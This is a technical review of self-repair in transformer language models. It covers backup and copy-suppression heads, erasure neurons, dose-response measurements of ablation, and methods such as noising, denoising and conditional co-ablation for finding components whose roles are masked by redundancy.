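
### Erasure by individual neurons

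McGrath and colleagues found that MLP layers also erase. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit rose most. This neuron usually lowered that logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the erasure.

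A few neurons can make up for much of the lost effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But which neurons help depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher can't just list the erasure neurons and freeze them.

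There are two reasons for caution about this result. Choosing the neuron that rose most favours neurons that started low, so chance would produce some of the pattern. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely respond and the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out, so the few most helpful neurons can add up to more than the layer's total repair.

### What backup heads read and write

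Backup heads and copy-suppression heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways. The table summarises what happens when the correct name is "Mary", according to *Copy Suppression*.

| Type of head | Effect of the name movers' output on attention to "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" on its logit | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression | Increases it | Lowers it | Attends less, so lowers the logit less |
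| Backup | Decreases it | Raises it | Attends more, so raises the logit more |

In the intact network, then, the name movers inhibit the backup heads. The evidence comes from the weights of GPT-2 small, which the researchers used to calculate how a name mover's output for each of 141 names in the vocabulary would affect a later head's attention to all of them. The copied name should rank near 1 out of 141 if the output shifts the later head's attention towards it, and near 141 if the output shifts attention away. The output shifted copy-suppression heads' attention towards the copied name and backup heads' attention away from it.

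It is less clear which signal the backup heads use. The name movers write strongly along the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary". When the researchers removed this direction from the name movers' output before it reached the later heads' attention, most backup heads behaved almost as before, so they must rely on something else that the name movers write. Even the copy-suppression heads depend only in part on the "Mary" direction. When the researchers broke down what makes head 10.7 attend to "Mary", the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this direction.

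The backup heads can copy names even when the name movers are not ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream from before the name movers had added to it, the backup heads began to copy names. They also sometimes copy names on general text in the intact network.

### Adding up the mechanisms

Gupta and colleagues measured these mechanisms together in their IOI experiments. They divided the effect of ablating name-copying heads into five quantities, all measured in logit difference:

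- **Deficit (D):** the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
- **Harm (H):** the fall in the model's final logit difference.
- **Release (R):** the reduction in opposition from copy-suppression heads.
- **Backup (B):** the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- **Normalisation (N):** the part of the change that the components' contributions, measured at the intact run's scale, don't account for.

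The change in the logit difference is −D + R + B + N, and harm is that change with its sign reversed, so

H = D − R − B − N.

The equation always holds because N is defined as the remainder. It shows where the lost score came back, but not what caused each component to change. "Backup" also includes cases where an MLP neuron erases less after the ablation, even though this is released opposition in the sense above. R therefore covers only the opposition that the chosen copy-suppression heads release.

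In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41, or about 9% of its final value. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest name-copying heads, the network recovered 0.97. Backup supplied 0.51 of this and release supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Excluding normalisation, as in the calculation for GPT-2 small, release accounts for about 39% of the repair in both models.

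Backup grew relative to release as more heads were ablated, and with 20 or more ablated it was at least twice as large. Release can't grow much beyond 0.41 unless the copy-suppression heads start to support the answer, whereas backup has no such limit. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21, and beyond about 140 heads it slightly increased the harm. In the largest ablations, the ablated heads had contributed more than the entire logit difference, yet the model still gave the correct name a higher logit on average.

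### Cutting one path instead of removing the head

An ablation changes what every later component receives, so a copy-suppression or backup head might respond directly to the loss of the ablated heads' output or to the changes this loss causes in other components. Gupta and colleagues separated these possibilities in the Pythia models with a path cut, which removed the name-copying heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it in place for every other component.

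The copy-suppression heads opposed the answer less after both the full ablation and the path cut, so they evidently respond directly to the name-copying heads' output. The backup heads' contribution rose after the full ablation but stayed about the same or fell slightly after the path cut. They seem to respond to some wider change in the network, such as a change in other heads that also respond to the name-copying heads.

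This result seems to conflict with the account of GPT-2 small, in which the name movers' output directly suppresses the backup heads. If Pythia's backup heads worked that way, the path cut should have activated them. Backup heads may work differently in the two model families. The weights in GPT-2 small also show only how one head could influence another, not how much it does on a given sentence. Nobody has yet run the same path cut on both models.

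### Why the larger Pythia models recover less

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference in recovery between Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B to copy suppression. The copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M, or 25% of its final value, compared with 0.2, or 5%, in Pythia-12B. The smaller model can therefore recover much more when these heads suppress less. If the deficit is 0.5, this effect alone leaves about 27% of it in Pythia-410M and nearly 90% in Pythia-12B.

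The table gives their measurements of each mechanism's contribution in all six models at a deficit of about 0.8, with backup from attention heads and MLP layers listed separately.

| Model | Deficit | Release | Backup: attention | Backup: MLPs | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
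| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Copy suppression can't be the whole explanation, because it dominates the repair only in Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B also recover everything they lose, but almost all of that recovery comes from other attention heads and none from release. Recovery drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, even though release increases, while the net response of the other attention heads falls from 0.75 to 0.09. These abrupt changes may be peculiarities of particular models rather than an effect of scale.

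The backup heads in Pythia-2.8B still limit the harm to the answer, as those in Pythia-12B do. When Gupta and colleagues froze 19 of them at their intact outputs, the harm rose from 0.48 to 1.32, an increase about nine times the net attention response. When they also froze the copy-suppression heads, the harm reached 1.77, twice the original deficit. The net attention response sums helpful and unhelpful changes and counts only each head's direct contribution to the output, whereas freezing a head can also affect the output through later components.

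Gupta and colleagues suggest that the stronger copy suppression in small models may correct an overshoot from earlier layers, whereas large models may form the answer more precisely from the start. They read off the logit difference after each layer, as if the network ended there. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. Checkpoints from the training of four models give the explanation some support, since overshoot and copy suppression broadly developed together. However, the overshoot depends on the choice of score. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the score peaked at the final layer in all six models.

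Small and large models also differ when compression damages the heads without removing them. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of name-copying heads to 4-bit precision, using a more careful method than in their earlier test on Pythia-410M alone. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one.

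Removing half of all the attention heads, but sparing the copy-suppression heads, gave less consistent results. When the removed half included many of the most important name-copying heads, larger models recovered less. When it was chosen at random, recovery stayed near zero and showed no clear trend with model size. Removing so many heads probably takes out many of the backup heads as well.

All of these measurements come from the IOI task, with sentences built from 30 templates, so they don't establish that larger models repair less in general. The 2024 version of *Copy Suppression* gives some independent support for the part about suppression. It reports that Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters have copy-suppression heads on general web text, but that these are much weaker than in smaller models. On the IOI task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into some that raise the correct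 name's score and others that lower it, and the paper concludes that these models probably solve the task differently. If so, comparing repair across model sizes on this task may partly compare different methods of finding the name.

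## Is it repair, or a side effect of how the network already works?

Much self-repair is a side effect of how the network already works. Some components make the answer less likely in the intact network, and they do this less when an ablation removes the signal they respond to. This may not explain every case, because some attention heads contribute almost nothing until a researcher removes another head.

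Dropout and iterative inference are proposed explanations for why training would produce a network that withstands ablation. Off-distribution artefacts and standing opposition would instead explain what happens inside the network when a researcher ablates part of it. These are different questions, so an explanation of each kind can be true at the same time.

### Training with dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, since dropout trains a network to work with some outputs missing. McGrath and colleagues then found the hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It may still have increased repair in GPT-2 small, but testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout.

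McGrath and colleagues were puzzled by their result because a language model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so the ability to cope with such a loss seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that the ability may help during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component (a kind of "natural dropout"), a network that can tolerate the break will do better. This conjecture remains untested.

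Recent work on damaged inputs provides only limited evidence about self-repair. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors, yet the 10-layer model found the right next number about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were wrong. However, Garg and Beck used ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1 during training, so the experiment can't show what happens without dropout. The experiment also damaged the input rather than the network. The remaining numbers may still reveal the rule, so one component didn't necessarily have to replace another.

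In a test closer to an ablation, they forced as many as all eight heads in a layer to attend uniformly to every earlier position. Accuracy on damaged sequences stayed near its usual level when averaged over layers. But they didn't measure whether later heads contributed more, so ordinary redundancy could explain this result too.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects the current guess at the next token. Suppose several heads can copy a name:

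1. An early component writes a signal that the sentence needs a name.
2. The first capable head copies the name and also writes a signal that the task is done.
3. Later heads that could have copied the name receive the second signal and stay inactive.

If a researcher ablates the head in step 2, a name is still needed and the "done" signal is missing, so a later head copies the name. This doesn't require any head to exist specifically as a backup.

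This fits the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, where the name movers' output inhibits the backup heads. To look for a "done" signal more directly, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream entering that same head and ran the model again. Some heads then had a smaller direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda call these self-repressing. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the direct effect shrank further as they increased the amount added from one to three to five times the original output.

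Self-repressing heads are suggestive but weak evidence. Other heads were self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect grew, and some showed both responses. The test may also create an off-distribution state, because a head never receives its own output in an ordinary run, let alone five times that output. And a head that responds in proportion to the added signal might have a fixed tendency to oppose it, without any signal that a task is done.

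The evidence that layers refine a guess is stronger than the evidence that this refinement causes repair. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running a block of layers repeatedly, without changing any weights, gives modest but consistent gains in accuracy. We would expect this if each extra pass corrected the guess further.

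But layers can refine a guess without being able to replace each other. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes small transformers trained on tasks with known correct probabilities. Each layer improved the model's estimate, yet removing any single layer increased the calibration error more than tenfold. Rushing and Nanda also point to tasks that need several steps in a fixed order. In the IOI circuit, for example, some heads steer the name movers away from one of the names, and it is hard to see how each of many layers could repeat that whole process.

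Explaining self-repair by iterative inference risks circular reasoning. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. Anyone who accepts that argument needs separate evidence for iterative inference before using it as the explanation.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't identify the mechanism behind a given ablation's effects. A later layer might complete a task that the ablated head left undone. Or it might normally tone down an overconfident guess, and do so less when ablation weakens the guess. Both count as correcting the current guess, but the later layer takes over the ablated head's work only in the first case.

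### Are the responses artefacts of abnormal states?

When Rushing and Nanda first found self-repair, they assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They became more cautious when they saw how much of it came from the final normalisation. They suspect that other instances may also be uninteresting consequences of pushing a model off-distribution. To reduce the risk of such effects, they suggest freezing the normalisation, avoiding zero ablation, or changing individual paths between components instead of a component's whole output.

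In GPT-2 small, the backup heads' response to an ablation depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the network is disturbed. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the three name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. They removed the name movers and each matched set separately, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more ablating each one mattered after the removal than before it. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time after the name movers were removed, but 40% of the time after the matched sets were removed, where chance is 50%.

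Ahmad and colleagues also found compensation when they kept the altered neurons within the range of values they take on real inputs. This rules out extreme values in those neurons as the cause, but not an unnatural combination of ordinary values.

The artefact hypothesis therefore accounts well for the repair that comes from normalisation, but poorly for responses that depend on one particular set of heads.

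### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, but in October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that it does. In their view, later components already respond to the ablated component in the intact network, and ablation only reveals this response by changing the signal those components receive.

An ordinary ablation can't test this claim, because it compares only two states, intact and ablated. A component that switches on suddenly could look exactly like one that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal.

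They asked four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed, and for each model they used only the pairs it judged correctly. In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

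Suppose a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At a dose of +1 the neuron carries its usual signal, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it signals the opposite verdict. For example, if a = 5 and a′ = 1, the midpoint is 3 and the common interventions give these doses:

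| Intervention | Value inserted | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Partner's value | 1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 3.4 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Resampling from another true statement | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| Resampling from a false statement | 0.8 | −1.1 |

A researcher who ablates a neuron usually wants a dose of 0. In this example, zero ablation more than reverses the signal, and resampling either barely changes it or reverses it, depending on the draw. Mean ablation comes closest, with an average dose of 0 if the reference data contain both verdicts equally often. The dose for a single pair can still be far from 0, because the formula divides by Δ, which is small when the pair hardly differs. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation.

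The same problem occurs on the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.9 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of sentence pairs, while mean-ablating name mover 9.6 did so for 40%.

This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since the dose varies with each prompt and each random draw. But Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this on general text, where the next token has thousands of alternatives and no single partner prompt defines the opposite answer.

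### A straight-line response

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of each model responded to the dose. Using only the weights, they chose directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Of these, 81 came after a core neuron and so could respond to it. Most were single MLP neurons.

At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, for which they had set the core to the opposite dose. They then measured how much the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. This fall, E, is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, E followed roughly a straight line:

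E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, because it pushes against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because it passes the core's signal on.

One of the strongest counterweights is neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, with own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16.

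| Dose | E from the line | Measured E, true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95 | −2.86 and −2.88 |
| −1 | −1.79 + 1.16 = −0.63 | −0.50 and −0.51 |

On the same line, E is −1.79 at a dose of 0. Neutralising the core therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which an ablation study would record as compensation. But the neuron opposes the correct verdict throughout this range, so it never takes over the core's function.

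Some counterweights begin to support the right verdict within the range. Neuron 8972 in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B switches from opposing the right verdict to supporting it at a dose of about −0.5. The neuron can switch without changing its behaviour, because the core now pushes toward the wrong verdict and a neuron that opposes the core will push toward the right one.

Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Another seven had slopes close to zero, and the remaining six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The large share of counterweights may partly reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. The test checked only whether each slope differed from zero, so it does not show that the 68 directions had straight-line responses.

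Straight lines fitted to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of at most 9% of a direction's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Joining the neighbouring measured points gave better predictions, and a curve did better still. The responses are therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a slight bend. Most flatten out beyond a dose of −1.

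The weights partly predict the strength of the response. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights each later direction uses to read the residual stream. Directions with better-aligned weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment isn't enough to determine whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, or what its exact slope is. It also correlates about equally well with a direction's contribution in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope. Even so, the correlation would be surprising if the responses were only a product of the intervention.

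Many of the same directions responded in the base versions of the models, before chat training. In Qwen2.5-7B, four of the strongest directions restored 22–27% of the lost logit difference in the base version and 9–10% in the chat version. Chat training therefore didn't create this opposition, though it remains unclear why pretraining did.

### The IOI heads

To test whether the pattern held outside their own task, Ahmad and colleagues applied doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged. This intervention can affect ten other heads in the known circuit, all in later layers. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

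Head 11.10, the other copy-suppression head, gave a curved response because the name movers affect it largely through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 as well, the curve became almost straight. The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded.

The flat responses of heads 10.1 and 10.6 are a problem for the general claim because these are two of the four backup heads that behave much like name movers. Of the other two, head 9.0 is in the same layer as the altered name movers, so it couldn't respond to them, and head 10.10 had a slope of only −0.02. The evidence for standing opposition is therefore weakest for the heads that look most like true backups.

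Gong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the contribution of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after all three name movers are removed. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond and measured contributions differently. Their result for head 10.6 also depends on which reference activations they used. With those from their true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

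### Released opposition or a recruited backup?

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until an ablation activates them, while Ahmad and colleagues describe the response as the release of a connection that was active all along. Three of the fitted neurons show that the same straight line can describe both views, even though they sound incompatible.

| Neuron | own | γ | E, intact (λ = +1) | E, core neutral (λ = 0) | Change |
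|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, 13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | Opposes less |
| Mistral, layer 24, 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | Goes from almost nothing to support |
| Mistral, layer 24, 5072 | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | Supports less |

Neuron 4907 in Mistral would look like a dormant backup in an ablation study, but its fitted line can also mean that its own support for the verdict and its opposition to the core cancel out in the intact model. Both descriptions are reasonable. A backup head that the name movers inhibit would also have a positive "own" value and a negative slope.

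A more useful question is whether a component supports the right answer once the ablated signal is gone, or only opposes it less. The fits include both kinds. Of the 52 counterweights, 19 have a positive "own" value, though most of these values are tiny. Gupta and colleagues also found both reduced opposition and backup on the IOI task.

A straight line is evidence against one simple version of recruitment, in which a component stays inactive until the core's signal falls below a fixed level and then switches on. That switch would produce a jump in the line, and five doses are enough to reveal a large one.

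A straight-line response is weaker evidence against abrupt switching on individual prompts, because each measured point is an average over roughly 500 statement pairs. Suppose a component switches on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, and these doses are spread evenly between +1 and −1. As the dose moves from +1 to −1, half of the pairs will have switched by 0 and three-quarters by −½, so the average will rise in a straight line. To rule this out, a researcher would need to examine the responses on individual pairs.

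Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no connection to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. One clear example would show that standing opposition can't explain all self-repair. Their search could easily have missed such a component in the chat models, because they examined only directions obviously linked to words about truth or falsity.

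### Beyond one true/false task

The true/false task suits the dose axis unusually well because it has two possible answers, every statement has a matched partner, and one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. The IOI task is a useful second test, but it is also a choice between two answers at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds when a model writes longer text.

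Components that write against the answer exist in other tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes "canceller" heads that lower the score of the right answer when a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. But ablating the cancellers together with the heads that write the answer had nearly the same effect as adding up the effects of ablating each group alone, which suggests that the cancellers respond little to those heads. In one canceller studied closely, almost all the opposition came from the labels of the examples in the prompt, so most of it would probably remain if a researcher ablated the heads that write the answer. A head can therefore oppose the answer in the intact network without compensating when another head is lost.

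## How can a masked role be found?

Ablating components one at a time can miss a role that other components can take over. To find such a role, researchers remove several components together, restore one component in a run where its substitutes are missing, or prevent later components from responding. None of these methods finds every masked role, and some hide roles that ordinary ablation reveals.

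### Two components, either of which is enough

Suppose a network acts as an OR gate, scoring 1 if component A or component B sends the right signal and 0 otherwise.

| Components removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, which is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, so the interaction accounts for all of the importance of A and B.

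Restoring a component works better for finding a masked role. When both signals are corrupted, the score is 0, and restoring either A or B raises it to 1 because the other component no longer masks its contribution.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats every circuit as a combination of OR gates, AND gates (which need both signals) and ADDER gates (where the contributions add up). It concludes that methods based on noising can't fully recover an OR gate. A circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate to be faithful, but it needs every branch to be complete. This fits the IOI task, where a circuit without backup heads was faithful but incomplete.

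The IOI heads behave like an imperfect OR gate. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backup heads lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − (0.28 + 0.30) = 0.72, more than half of the joint loss.

Restoration is better at revealing a masked primary component than an inactive backup. It copies in a component's output from the clean prompt, and a backup that was inactive on that prompt produced almost no output.

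### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how noising and denoising differ. Let M be the component, and let Y(corrupted, M clean) be the score on the corrupted prompt when M has its output from the clean prompt. Then:

- **Denoising effect** = Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(corrupted)
- **Noising effect** = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted)
- **INT** = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

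The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus INT. The denoising effect is called "pure" because only M carries information about the clean prompt, while everything that bypasses M stays corrupted. INT measures how much M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

| How A and B combine | Denoising A | INT | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND gate | 0 | +1 | 1 |
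| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The signs are easy to confuse because the same redundancy in the OR gate gives an INT of −1 and an interaction between A and B of +1. INT is negative because A matters less when the rest of the network is working, while the interaction between A and B is positive because B matters more once A is gone.

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.58 and an INT of −2.28, which leaves a noising effect of only 0.29. Name mover 9.6 ranks second of the 144 heads under denoising and 142nd under noising. Its noising effect is −0.47, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that this head harms task performance.

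### Why larger changes produce larger interactions

For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses M. H contains the second derivatives of the score, averaged over the states between the four runs, so it measures the curvature of the later computation. If the later layers respond linearly, H and INT are both zero.

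A smooth version of the OR gate shows the effect of size. Its score is m + b − mb, where m is the signal from M and b is the signal from the rest of the network. Both signals are 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Clean value of m and b | Denoising M | INT | Noising M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A tenfold larger change makes the denoising effect ten times larger but INT a hundred times larger, because INT multiplies two changes together.

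The same pattern appears when Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank attention heads by both methods. The rankings agree less when the two prompts differ more.

| Task | What changes between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
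| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | The starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

Choosing very similar prompts isn't enough to solve the problem. When the names merely swap places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and noising leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

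The interaction is also nearly absent from a common kind of benchmark that uses small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tested. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still miss backups in a trained model.

### Removing all the heads does less damage than removing the circuit

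Interactions between groups of heads can be larger than the effect of ablating a whole group. On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than the smaller ablation on 860 of the pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so they then favour the wrong name. The interaction is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, which could not have been predicted from any set of single-head scores.

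### Subtracting the interaction hides other heads

Ranking heads by the denoising effect instead excludes INT, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that it hides a different part of the circuit. Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help to pass that information on, rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them does under denoising. Head 8.6, which uses their information to steer the name movers, falls from first place to 133rd.

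These heads belong to AND structures. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of the nine heads has little effect while the others still carry corrupted signals. A researcher has to run both methods to find both redundant and cooperating heads.

INT also doesn't identify which components overlap. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers all have a negative INT, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. Their negative INT must therefore come mainly from other parts of the network. In contrast, the effect of head 10.2, whose INT is only −0.07, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

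Ablating components in pairs can reveal unsuspected overlaps. Earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit mostly as a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it. Mean-ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and mean-ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This interaction, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, means that each layer partly compensates for the other.

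A full search soon becomes expensive, however. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by asking which components start to matter after a particular set has gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the three name movers.
2. For each other head u, remove u from the intact network and measure the change in the output.
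3. Remove S, then remove u as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. This measure ignores any shift that raises all logits equally and doesn't require the researcher to know the right answer.

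The subtraction removes the importance that a head already had. It also separates backup heads from heads that stop opposing the answer once the name movers are gone. If a copy-suppression head does this, removing it has less effect than before, so its score is negative.

Removing S as a group captures every interaction between u and the set. If S contains A and B, the change in u's effect includes the interaction of u with A, of u with B, and of u with both together. For the three name movers and 141 other heads, the method takes 283 forward passes beyond the intact run. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567 and miss those between u and more than one name mover. However, the method gives only the sum of the interactions, so those in opposite directions can cancel.

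### Can scores from the intact network find a dormant backup?

Gong and colleagues prove that they can't always do so. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the activity of a backup. The strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q)b.

When q = 1, the strength is 1 whatever b is. We now add a component n that never affects the answer, and give both b and n an activity of 1.

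| | Activity | Effect of a small change | Effect of removal | Effect of removal after S has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three columns describe the intact network and are identical for b and n, so any score that uses only these columns must rank the two components equally.

Real backups are rarely this silent, so how well each score detects them matters in practice. Gong and colleagues tested whether each score ranks the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small above the other heads, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

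| Method | State of the network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution | Both | 0.971 |

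The comparison of 0.941 with 0.665 is the paper's main result, but the last three rows qualify it. Heads that are active together with the name movers, or that attend to the correct name, are easy to find without removing anything. The proof doesn't cover these methods because they use more than each head's own activity and effect. However, the attention test requires the researcher to know what the backups do. The top score is partly circular, since Wang and colleagues originally identified the backup heads by almost the same measurement.

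A ranking with a high AUROC can also contain errors near the top. Only four of the eight backups are among conditional co-ablation's top eight heads, and about six are in the top 20. The list of eight is somewhat arbitrary, so some of the apparent errors may be real backups. Gong and colleagues also built a separate reference list of dormant name-copying heads without removing any name movers. On that list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

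The researcher has to supply the primary set, and the result depends heavily on it. Sets that matched the name movers in depth and damage scored about 0.40, and a set of induction heads scored 0.36. Adding four irrelevant heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74. An incomplete set does much less harm, as a single name mover scored 0.94. The choice of replacement value matters little. Zero, mean, resample and random Gaussian values all scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

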